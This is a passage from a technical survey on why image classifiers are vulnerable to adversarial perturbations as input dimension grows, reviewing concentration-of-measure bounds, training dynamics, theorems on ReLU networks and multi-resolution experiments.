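In high dimension, the bound is positive only if γ is at least about λ/π. For λ = 0.80, this requires changing each pixel value by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues typically had a γ between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to changing each pixel value by 0.001 to 0.01. At γ = 10⁻⁴ and d = 3,072, the bound is a negative number with more than a thousand digits.

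Shafahi and colleagues suggested that their argument would still apply to images on a thin surface if a little random noise were added to every pixel, which gives the set a positive volume. This helps little if the images vary in only a few directions. Even noise of ±8/255 spreads each pixel over a width of only 0.063, which corresponds to λ ≈ 2.8, so the density remains far too high for the bound.

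The volume estimates are unreliable. A box has nonzero volume only if there are more images than coordinates, and the largest images have 27,648 coordinates. Each seed class has only 300 images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, to reach at least 30,000 per class. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

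With barely more images than coordinates, the box is too thin in many directions. For 30,000 independent images from a normal distribution, this error alone would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32. Altered copies of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the real error may be larger, and part of the measured rise in λ is probably an artefact. Other errors have the opposite effect, since rotated and cropped copies can widen the box, and a box includes a lot of empty space.

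These errors make the growth of λ uncertain, but they hardly affect the conclusion about the theorem. At γ = 10⁻⁴, the bound gives no information once λ exceeds about 0.0003, and the smallest average in the table is more than 2,500 times that value.

Much of the localisation is also common to all the classes. The box around the whole seed collection has an exponent of 0.43 at 32 pixels and 2.31 at 96, and the exponents for the individual classes are only 0.37 and 0.60 higher. The measurements mainly show that photographs of seeds occupy a tiny part of the cube, not that the classes are separated within it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation intractable to check for real images. The best available evidence for it comes from Yang and colleagues, who measured distances between images of different classes that are larger than the perturbations used in the usual attacks,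 though only in finite samples.

### Errors near real images

Without estimating volumes, researchers can measure how close a small set of errors must come to other images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of MNIST would allow the errors to be about five times as far away. The distant region lies along a direction in which the digits vary a lot. They also found a region only 0.084 away on average, along a direction with little variation.

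*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that for normally distributed data with an ℓ2 attacker, the limit depends on the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose the average brightness of photographs is normally distributed, again with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 1%. An attacker who adds 8/255 to every pixel value raises the average by about a third of a standard deviation, which increases the error from 1% to 2.2%, regardless of the number of pixels.

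Prescott and colleagues then searched for the half-space of errors that an attacker could exploit least. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they estimate that concentration of measure would still allow an imperfect classifier a robust accuracy of more than 93%, compared with about 82% in the best earlier estimate. Networks have reached only 74%, so concentration doesn't explain most of their errors under attack. However, the estimate doesn't use the labels, and it doesn't show that a classifier with its errors in that half-space exists. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already concluded that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial examples, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, judges that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain them by itself.

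Concentration of measure does apply to random noise added to an image, because the noise varies in all d directions even if the images don't. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this to relate two kinds of error. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation τ in every coordinate. Then there must be an error within

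$$\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

of the original image. This is the same formula as the safe radius in randomised smoothing. For τ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a length of about 5.5 at d = 3,072 and 39 at d = 150,528, so errors that random noise finds far away imply an error very close by, and the contrast grows with √d.

In two examples from that paper, the formula predicted errors at distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and an attack found them at 0.159 and 0.189. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images moved the errors further away mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

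## Does training find the smooth classifiers that separation allows?

Concentration of measure explains only part of trained networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for much flatter functions to separate them. But a network starts from random weights, and ordinary training constrains its outputs only at the training points. The network can therefore end up steep in directions where it could have been flat, and this can get worse as the ambient dimension d grows.

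### Steepness before training

A network's gradient at an input lists the output's slope along each of the d input coordinates. When the allowed change r is small, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the output by about r times the sum of the absolute slopes, and an ℓ2 attacker by about r times the gradient's Euclidean length, as with a linear classifier. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) calculates how both quantities depend on d before training, when the weights are random.

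Consider a single neuron that reads every pixel. Standard practice is to draw its weights at random with variance 1/d, which keeps the output at a similar size however many inputs there are. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the output is typically no larger than about 1. The absolute weights add up to about 0.8·√d, so an attacker who changes every pixel by r can shift the output by

$$0.8\,r\sqrt d .$$

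At r = 8/255 the shift is 1.4 for d = 3,072 and 9.7 for d = 150,528.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that an attack's effect on the score would grow in proportion to the input dimension d because they kept the typical weight fixed, whereas here the typical weight shrinks like 1/√d. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score itself can grow as fast as the attack's effect on it. That doesn't happen with random weights, because they are unrelated to the image, so most of the products of weights and pixels cancel. The effects of the attacker's changes all add, because the attacker chooses the sign of each one.

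Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for deep networks with ReLU activations. A wider network has more paths from a pixel to the output, but its standard initial weights are smaller, and the two effects cancel. The gradient's Euclidean length therefore doesn't depend on d or on the architecture, while the sum of absolute slopes grows like √d. Extra coordinates help an attacker who can change every pixel by a fixed amount, but not one limited to a fixed ℓ2 radius. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not the residual connections that many image classifiers use. Starting with smaller weights in every layer wouldn't fix this, because the signal in a deep network would fade before reaching the output.

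### Steepness after training on enlarged images

The theorem does not cover trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested them. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel into a block, then trained convolutional networks with similar structures and equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute slopes still grew in proportion to √d. An attack of only 0.2/255 per pixel changed more answers on larger images, although accuracy without an attack was the same at every size.

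This loss of robustness isn't inherent in the data. Copying pixels leaves the ℓ∞ distances between images unchanged. A network that first averaged each block back into one pixel would be exactly as robust as a network for the small images, but ordinary training didn't find such a network.

Training on attacked images came much closer. As the training attacks got stronger, the dependence on d weakened and then disappeared, and networks for all four sizes had the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Accuracy fell somewhat, starting at about the attack strength where the dependence had nearly disappeared.

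Penalising steepness directly should have a similar effect to training on attacked images, because for small r, training on an equal mix of original and attacked images amounts to adding r/2 times the sum of the loss's absolute slopes to the training loss. The two methods gave nearly the same trade-off on images of the original size, but the tests with different image sizes did not include gradient penalties.

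Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran a test in which they shrank photographs that were originally 256 pixels a side, instead of enlarging small ones. Vulnerability again grew with image size after ordinary training. But when the classifiers were trained on attacked images, the full-size photographs gave a better trade-off than the shrunken ones, so the extra pixels helped when training controlled the classifier's slopes.

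During training, the slopes shrank at the training images but grew at the test images, and the gap between the two scaled like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial steepness away from the training points. Stopping training early reduced adversarial vulnerability.

### Directions that training leaves alone

When the data fill only a k-dimensional part of the space, the initial steepness can survive training because each step changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. If a coordinate is zero in every training input, its weight keeps its random initial value. The same is true of the weights' component in any direction perpendicular to all the inputs.

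Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this into a theorem. The data lie on a flat k-dimensional subspace, and gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons. Suppose that a of the neurons are active at an input in the subspace, which means that their output isn't cut off at zero. With probability at least 1 − e^(−(d−k)/16), the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace then has a length of at least

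$$\sqrt{\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{d-k}{2d}} .$$

With half the neurons active, k = 20 and d = 3,072, this is 0.50. If the coordinates have a typical size of 1, the input's length is about 55. A network output of 5 would fall to zero after a perpendicular step of about 10 if the slope stayed constant.

The bound hardly changes once d is much larger than k, since (d − k)/d is already 0.993 in this example, so adding more unused directions soon makes little difference to an ℓ2 attacker. But the leftover weights are random and spread over all the coordinates, so the sum of absolute slopes keeps growing like √d. This could be one reason Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still saw that growth after training.

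A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that moving along it will change the network's answer, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perpendicular change to the input that does. They add up the leftover parts of the weights, with signs chosen to raise the neurons that count against the current answer and lower those that support it. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only its sign and length vary. If a fixed share of the neurons counts against the answer and d is much larger than k, the length needed is proportional to the network's output.

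This second theorem requires d − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d). For k = 20, this allows at most 8 neurons at d = 3,072 and about 200 at d = 150,528. Melamed and colleagues say the condition comes from their method of proof.

Two changes to training reduce the perpendicular slope. One is to start with smaller weights, since the slope is proportional to the initial weights. The other is to add a penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks the leftover parts by a constant factor at every step, while nothing in the data pushes them back up. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, 100,000 steps reduce them to 0.7% of their initial size.

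Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. The smaller weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the subspace spanned by those components, but hardly changed it for attacks within the subspace.

Real images lie only approximately on a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance, but the others still contain information. Prach and Lampert's ordinary network reached 85% accuracy using components that together account for 2% of the variance, so training does adjust weights in directions where images hardly vary. The theorem describes the extreme case where those directions contain no information.

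### The classifier that ignores unused directions

A classifier without this weakness always exists for data with unused coordinates. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) states that if some coordinates are zero in all the data, a classifier that reads only the other coordinates can achieve the lowest possible error under attack.

For any classifier f, let g be the classifier that sets the unused coordinates to zero and then applies f. If an attacker's change to an input makes g misclassify it, then the same change with its unused coordinates set to zero makes f misclassify it. Setting coordinates to zero never makes a change larger in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, so this second change is also within the attacker's limit. An attacker who can make g fail on an input can therefore make f fail on it too.

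For a tilted subspace, a perpendicular projection has the same effect against an ℓ2 attacker. It may not against an ℓ∞ attacker, because projecting a change onto a tilted subspace can increase the change's largest coordinate.

Dobriban and colleagues also find the best classifiers for two normally distributed classes with averages μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the flat boundary halfway between them is the best choice both with and without an ℓ2 attacker. Its error under attacks of size r is

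$$\Phi\big(r-\|\mu\|_2\big) .$$

With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the error is 0.13% without an attack and 2.3% at r = 1, in any dimension. If one class is more common, the best boundary under attack differs from the best boundary without one, so no classifier is optimal in both cases.

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best linear classifier subtracts r from the size of each coordinate's average and gives no weight to coordinates whose average is smaller than r in size. Training only for accuracy on unaltered data would give those coordinates weight, because they contain some evidence about the class, so even with unlimited examples it produces the wrong weights for resisting this attacker.

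### When each cluster has its own offset

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover initial weights can't be the main cause of vulnerability, because they become negligible at convergence. In their own model, the trained weights respond to each cluster's random offset, so the vulnerability remains at convergence whatever the initial weights were.

If the offsets are about as long as the cluster averages and the number of clusters is fixed, Haldar and colleagues' bound on the ℓ2 size of a successful attack outside the data's own directions levels off at order √k as d grows. The attack is spread over more coordinates, so the bound on its ℓ∞ size falls roughly like √(k/d), apart from a logarithmic factor. Increasing d from 3,072 to 150,528 with the same k would reduce the ℓ∞ bound about sixfold.

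An experiment tested the prediction on 1,000 artificial data points with k = 100. As d grew, a shorter ℓ2 attack was enough to reduce accuracy to 10%, and a smaller share of the attack lay in the directions spanned by the data. Smaller initial weights and a penalty on large weights helped only slightly.

In a second simulation, Haldar and colleagues fixed d at 2,000 and raised k, which made the networks more robust. They think this happened because the data's own directions hold more information when k is larger. But the distance between clusters also grew like √k, so the greater separation could explain the improvement.

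They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits with grey borders of different widths. A border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156 without changing any distance between images. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool, and the ℓ2 size of the necessary attack again fell and then levelled off. Fashion-MNIST gave similar results under ℓ∞ attacks.

In this test, training fails to find a classifier that ignores the border, even though such a classifier would be as robust as one for the original digits. The test differs from the theorem's setting because every image has the same border and a convolutional network applies the same filters to the border as to the digit.

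Haldar and colleagues suggest that training on attacked images works because the attacks vary in all d directions, which leaves no direction unused. By the same reasoning, this training should need more data, because the inputs are now d-dimensional.

### Nearly perpendicular training points

High dimension helps separation most when the training points are nearly perpendicular to each other, as random points on a sphere are. Such data have no low-dimensional structure, yet training can still produce a fragile network, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove for two-layer ReLU networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*.

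The training inputs have length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. If the inner product of any two inputs is at most c·d in absolute value, for some c below 1, a network with one neuron per training point can classify every training point correctly, even after any change to the point of ℓ2 length up to (1 − c)·√d/4. With c = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this limit is about 12.5.

Training finds other classifiers because of its implicit bias, an undesigned tendency towards certain solutions. Vardi and colleagues consider gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps and a logistic or exponential loss. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the loss can still fall if the weights grow. Earlier work showed that the proportions between the weights then approach a stationary point of a different problem, that of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping the output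 for every training point at least 1 from zero on the correct side. A stationary point satisfies the usual conditions for a minimum but need not be one.

An example from the paper shows why a network with small weights can be fragile. It compares two networks, each with one neuron per input, on d perpendicular inputs x₁, …, x_d of length √d, half labelled +1 and half −1.

- A robust network uses the weights 2x_j/d and an offset of −1 in neuron j. Its neurons output 1 at their own input, and the offset keeps them switched off at the others. An attacker has to move an input by √d/2 before any other neuron switches on, which is 27.7 at d = 3,072.
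- A fragile network uses the weights x_j/d and no offset. It gives the same outputs at the training points, but each input now lies exactly where all the other neurons switch on. A small step towards every input with the opposite label activates half of the neurons slightly, and their effects add. A change of length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 flips the answer from +1 to −1 at every dimension.

The offsets give the robust network a large sum of squared weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. If we choose these factors to minimize each network's sum, then at d = 3,072 the sum is about 6,100 for the robust network and about 111 for the fragile one.

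The general theorem covers n training points with inner products of at most q in absolute value, where

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(q+1)} ,$$

and each label makes up at least a fixed share of the data. Every stationary point of the minimisation problem is then fragile, however wide the network is. A single direction, the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels, flips the answer at every training point with a change whose length is of order √(d/n).

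| Training inputs | Largest n covered | Safe radius of a robust network | Change that fools the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products below a constant | order d | order √d | order 1 |
| Random points on the sphere | order √d/log d | order √d | order d^(1/4)·√(log d) |

In both rows, the trained network falls further behind the robust one as d grows. The attack's direction depends only on the data, so the attack works on every two-layer network that training might reach. This agrees with the common observation that an attack made for one network often fools others.

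The condition on n is very restrictive. At d = 3,072, it allows 1,024 exactly perpendicular points but only about eight random ones. A corollary relaxes the condition by counting only the points on the margin, where the output has the correct sign and an absolute value of exactly 1. The attack then provably works on those points.

Vardi and colleagues also tested larger samples of random points with random labels, with d between 100 and 1,000 and n up to d^1.5, or about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest margin, and moving these points along the same direction by much less than √d flipped all their predicted labels. With n = d, widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

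The result on width contrasts with the experiment by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, in which only the narrower networks became steeper as d grew. But they measured slopes at random points, which can miss steep places near the training data.

The theorem also describes the limit of very long training. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice. The theorem concerns attacks on the training points, whereas Melamed and colleagues' result applies to any input in the data's subspace. In 2023, Frei and colleagues extended the argument to clustered data. Their theorem covers new inputs from the same clusters, which the trained network classifies correctly but which remain vulnerable to attack. Haldar and colleagues built their model on this extension.

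### Inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class

If training leaves a network unconstrained in most directions, it should classify many inputs that look nothing like cats as cats. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs in the pixel cube for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

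They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} ,$$

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal component. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it is equal in every direction. They also apply their nearest-neighbour estimate of k, which gives only a lower bound for the networks' sets.

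| Inputs | d | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Set for an ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Set for the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Set for CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

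CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so the set for a description such as "a photo of a bedroom" contains the images that score above a threshold. The set for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, although their training did not aim to lower the dimension. Random noise was also further from the lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until these dimensions approach those of natural images. They call the current gap between the two "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

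The participation ratio doesn't count the directions in which an input can move without leaving the set. A network's probabilities change continuously, so every input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small d-dimensional ball of inputs that also exceed 0.9. This holds for robust networks too, and robustness requires such a neighbourhood around each image. If a class consisted of the real cat photographs plus every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, it would extend in all 3,072 directions, but its participation ratio would still be about 10 because the changes add so little variance.

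The sampling method also accounts for part of the correlation between dimension and distance from noise. The starting noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio is close to d. For the least robust networks, a tiny adjustment was enough to pass 0.9, so the samples were almost the original noise and their ratio had to be near 3,072. It is still striking that an ordinary network can confidently assign almost any noise image to any class after such a small change.

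The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks often give the correct class a probability of at least 0.95, whereas robust ones give it only 0.6 to 0.7 on the test images they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 therefore excludes many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly, which alone could make its set smaller and further away.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes fragility by calculating the distance from a random point in the cube to a randomly placed ellipsoid. With d = 3,072, the average squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. But even the smaller value means a distance of about 7, four times the greatest ℓ2 length of an 8/255 attack. The calculation shows that sets of higher dimension tend to be closer, but not that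 they are close enough for such an attack to reach them.

The samples' appearance gives us information that doesn't depend on how we define dimension. For most networks and classes, the samples look like noise to a person. But in one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the participation ratios for these classes were only 140, 133 and 80. The adjustments had moved the initial noise image in directions that matter to human vision. This hardly ever happened with less robust networks.

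## What happens when the same images are classified at higher resolution?

Resizing an image changes the ambient dimension d but hardly changes what the image shows, so it tests the effect of dimension more directly than comparing different data sets does. However, larger versions of a photograph can also contain finer detail.

### Enlarged digits

In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They trained similar networks on digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. After ordinary training, attacks of the same ℓ2 length fooled the networks trained on larger digits far more often, although the enlarged digits were further apart.

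A theorem in the same paper shows that enlarging the digits makes adversarial examples neither harder nor easier to avoid, once distances are scaled to match. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance r for at least some share of a class, then every classifier of digits b times as wide and tall has them within b·r for at least the same share. The reverse also holds. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

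- To use a large-digit classifier on small digits, enlarge each digit first. Enlarging copies every pixel's change b² times, which multiplies the change's ℓ2 length by b. An attack of length r on the small digit therefore gives an attack of length b·r on the large one.
- To use a small-digit classifier on large digits, average each block back into one pixel. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so a change of length b·r shrinks to at most r. An attack on the large digit therefore gives an attack on the small one.

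The per-coordinate distortion (MSE) at the limit is the same at every size, because the squared length and the number of coordinates both grow by a factor of b².

Networks trained on attacked digits followed this rule. Their curves of attack success against ℓ2 perturbation length were twice as wide at 56 pixels as at 28, and twice as wide again at 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were nearly as robust as possible. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because a mediocre classifier would also show it if training found an equivalent version of that classifier at each size.

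Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 coordinates). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs. The smaller distance between CIFAR-10 classes may also contribute. The closest MNIST digits from different classes in Risse and colleagues' sample were 3.03 apart in ℓ2. Doubling the side length raises this to 6.06, compared with 3.61 for CIFAR-10.

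### Resizing by interpolation

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) enlarged and shrank MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images using bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. They trained convolutional networks in the ordinary way and measured how many correctly classified images were still classified correctly under four kinds of attack. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also lower at very small sizes under every attack except Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a change with a small ℓ2 norm.

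Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results at small sizes to overfitting, since accuracy without an attack fell there too. Shrinking can also bring classes closer together, because averaging removes differences confined to a few pixels. For large sizes, the weakness of ordinary training that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on enlarged images is a better explanation than Sun and colleagues' suggestion that examples lie closer together in high dimension. Enlarging an image hardly changes ℓ∞ distances and increases ℓ2 distances.

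Larger images also seem to help attackers who cannot see inside a network. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of such attacks, reports that ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet photographs succeeded less often when the images were smaller. Resizing alone lowered the networks' accuracy, so the benchmark measured how much the attack raised the error rate.

Haldar and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension k of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. At each size, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to about 99% accuracy. Between the smallest and largest images, d rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200. Their three estimates of k barely changed. One stayed at 12, and the others rose from 21 to 23 and from 29 to 31. Attacks with a fixed ℓ∞ radius succeeded more often at higher resolution.

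Haldar and colleagues take this as support for their theory that the gap between d and k causes vulnerability. But k stayed almost constant, so the gap grew along with d, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The estimates of k may also miss fine detail. They depend mainly on the directions in which images vary most, but Prach and Lampert's ordinary networks could classify CIFAR-10 well from directions with very little variance.

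### 192 networks at four resolutions

The largest test of resolution so far is the June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. They shrank the three image collections from their localisation measurements to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 coordinates. The tasks were:

- identifying 15 kinds of vegetable seed from 4,500 photographs
- identifying 30 kinds of food from 15,000 photographs
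- identifying which of ten AI generators had produced an image, using 17,411 images

For each task and size, they trained four kinds of network. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50. The fourth was a small classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, whose weights they left unchanged. They tested each kind with four treatments: ordinary training, further training on a mix of clean and attacked images, JPEG compression of the input, and using another network to remove noise from the input. In total, there were 64 networks per task and 192 overall, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

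The attack followed the gradient in small steps, up to 5,000 of them, until the network's answer changed. Its nominal ℓ2 limit of 1,000 had no effect, because it exceeded the distance between opposite corners of the cube of all images even at 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recorded the distortion of each successful attack, then found the distortion within which they could fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust network at each image size.

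| Task | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 | 15-fold |
| Food | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 | 5.6-fold |
| AI generators | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 23-fold |

For food images at 64 pixels, fooling the classifier took a distortion of 316 millionths, or a typical change of 4.5/255 per coordinate, compared with 1.9/255 at 400 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension rises. They suggest that the effect is strongest when classifying images by AI generator because that task relies on weaker cues.

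The best network sometimes changed with image size. For food, ResNet-50 trained on attacked images was the most robust at every size, so that row compares the same network throughout. For seeds, an EfficientNet was best at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. Most of the 15-fold fall happened between 64 and 128 pixels, where the best network changed, and the fall from 128 to 400 pixels was only 2.3-fold. For AI generators, taking the best network at each size hides larger losses. A MobileNet trained on attacked images was the most robust at 64 pixels, but its figure fell about 340-fold by 400 pixels.

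The figures also exclude images that a network misclassifies without an attack. The networks for larger images were typically more accurate, so they could still classify more images correctly overall when the changes were very small.

### The same results in ℓ2

The ℓ2 length of a change is the square root of the product of its distortion and d, the number of coordinates, so a fall in distortion doesn't necessarily mean that attacks got shorter. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies d by 39, so the ℓ2 length rises unless the distortion falls at least 39-fold. The next table gives both measures for some of the convolutional networks.

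| Task | Network | Training | Fall in distortion | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | ResNet-50 | On attacked images | 5.6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| Food | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 7.8-fold | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food | MobileNet | Ordinary | 28-fold | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food | EfficientNet | Ordinary | 14-fold | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| AI generators | ResNet-50 | On attacked images | 235-fold | 0.80 | 0.32 |
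| AI generators | ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| AI generators | MobileNet | Ordinary | 92-fold | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| AI generators | EfficientNet | Ordinary | 8.4-fold | 0.28 | 0.60 |

Against an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 radius, the food classifiers became more robust at higher resolution. For AI generators, whether higher resolution helps depends on the network, even without any defence. The perturbation needed to fool EfficientNet was twice as large at 400 pixels as at 64, while the one needed to fool ResNet-50 was about half as large.

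But the images also move apart when they get larger. The ℓ2 distance between the same two photographs grows about 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels, or slightly more if the larger versions differ in fine detail. For the best food classifier, the length of the attack grew only 2.65-fold, so relative to the distance between images, it fell to about 42% of its earlier size. On the food and AI-generator tasks, every combination of network and treatment had a lower distortion at 400 pixels than at 64, which means the distance between images always grew faster than the length of the attack.

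### Whether the images or the networks are to blame

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. The theorems based on concentration of measure are already uninformative here because the image classes are strongly localised. The part of Shafahi and colleagues' proof that uses averaging narrows the question further, because it works for any images, not just enlarged ones.

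The best 64-pixel food classifier can also classify 256-pixel photographs if a first step averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels. Averaging can't increase the distortion, so fooling the combined classifier takes at least as much distortion as fooling the original, about 316 millionths by the same measure. The experiment used bilinear interpolation instead of averaging, which produces slightly different photographs. Fooling the best network trained directly on 256-pixel photographs took only 87 millionths. So a classifier that resists larger changes per coordinate exists at high resolution, but training didn't find it.

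This classifier would also have the lower accuracy of the 64-pixel network. Some photographs may be recognisable only from fine detail, which a small change can erase. If so, the networks for larger images correctly classify some additional photographs that no classifier could protect well, and these photographs count against the networks in the 90% figure. This could matter most for AI generators, where the evidence may consist of faint traces.

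The training attacks may also have been too weak at high resolution. They took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, no training example moved further than 2 at any resolution. To keep up with the growing distance between images, the attacks would have had to move examples as far as 12.5 at 400 pixels. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used training attacks with the same strength per pixel at every size, robustness stopped depending on resolution once the attacks were strong enough. The 2026 results therefore don't show that classifiers trained on attacked images must become less robust as resolution rises.

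Pretraining may also have influenced the results. The convolutional networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, and their filters span a fixed number of pixels. A filter that covers a whole seed at 64 pixels might cover only part of its edge at 400. Some of the differences between image sizes may therefore reflect how well the scale of the images matched that of the pretraining images.

The distortion needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on food fell 6.5-fold as image resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. A larger network input can't explain this, because CLIP's encoder accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels. The researchers resized every image to fit, so the encoder's input always had 150,528 coordinates. Enlarged small images lack fine detail, which may change how close they are to the decision boundary. An attacker who alters a small image before it is enlarged can also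 make only smooth changes to the encoder's input.

All these figures are upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool a network, because a better attack might find a smaller one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size to keep the changes small, but how close the attack comes to the smallest change could still vary with resolution. JPEG compression makes this variation harder to judge, because its rounding can mislead an attack that follows gradients.

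### Choosing the wrong answer

The same study found that targeted attacks, which have to produce a particular wrong label, also needed less distortion at higher resolution. The table shows the ratio of the distortion needed for a targeted attack to that needed for an untargeted one, for the most robust networks and averaged over the target labels.

| Task | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
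|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Food | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| AI generators | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube, an attacker who can reach almost any other label needs only a fixed extra ℓ2 length to reach a particular one. For 30 labels with equal shares, this extra length is √(ln 30/π) ≈ 1.04 in any dimension d. At a fixed distortion, the length of an attack grows like √d, so the extra length becomes negligible relative to the attack's length as d increases.

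For food, the ratio shrank as predicted, but the extra length of targeted attacks over untargeted ones grew instead of staying fixed, from about 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400. The theorem also requires the density of each class to stay bounded as d grows, which is implausible for photographs given their measured localisation. The theorem therefore probably does not explain the shrinking ratio.

### Certified radii and image size

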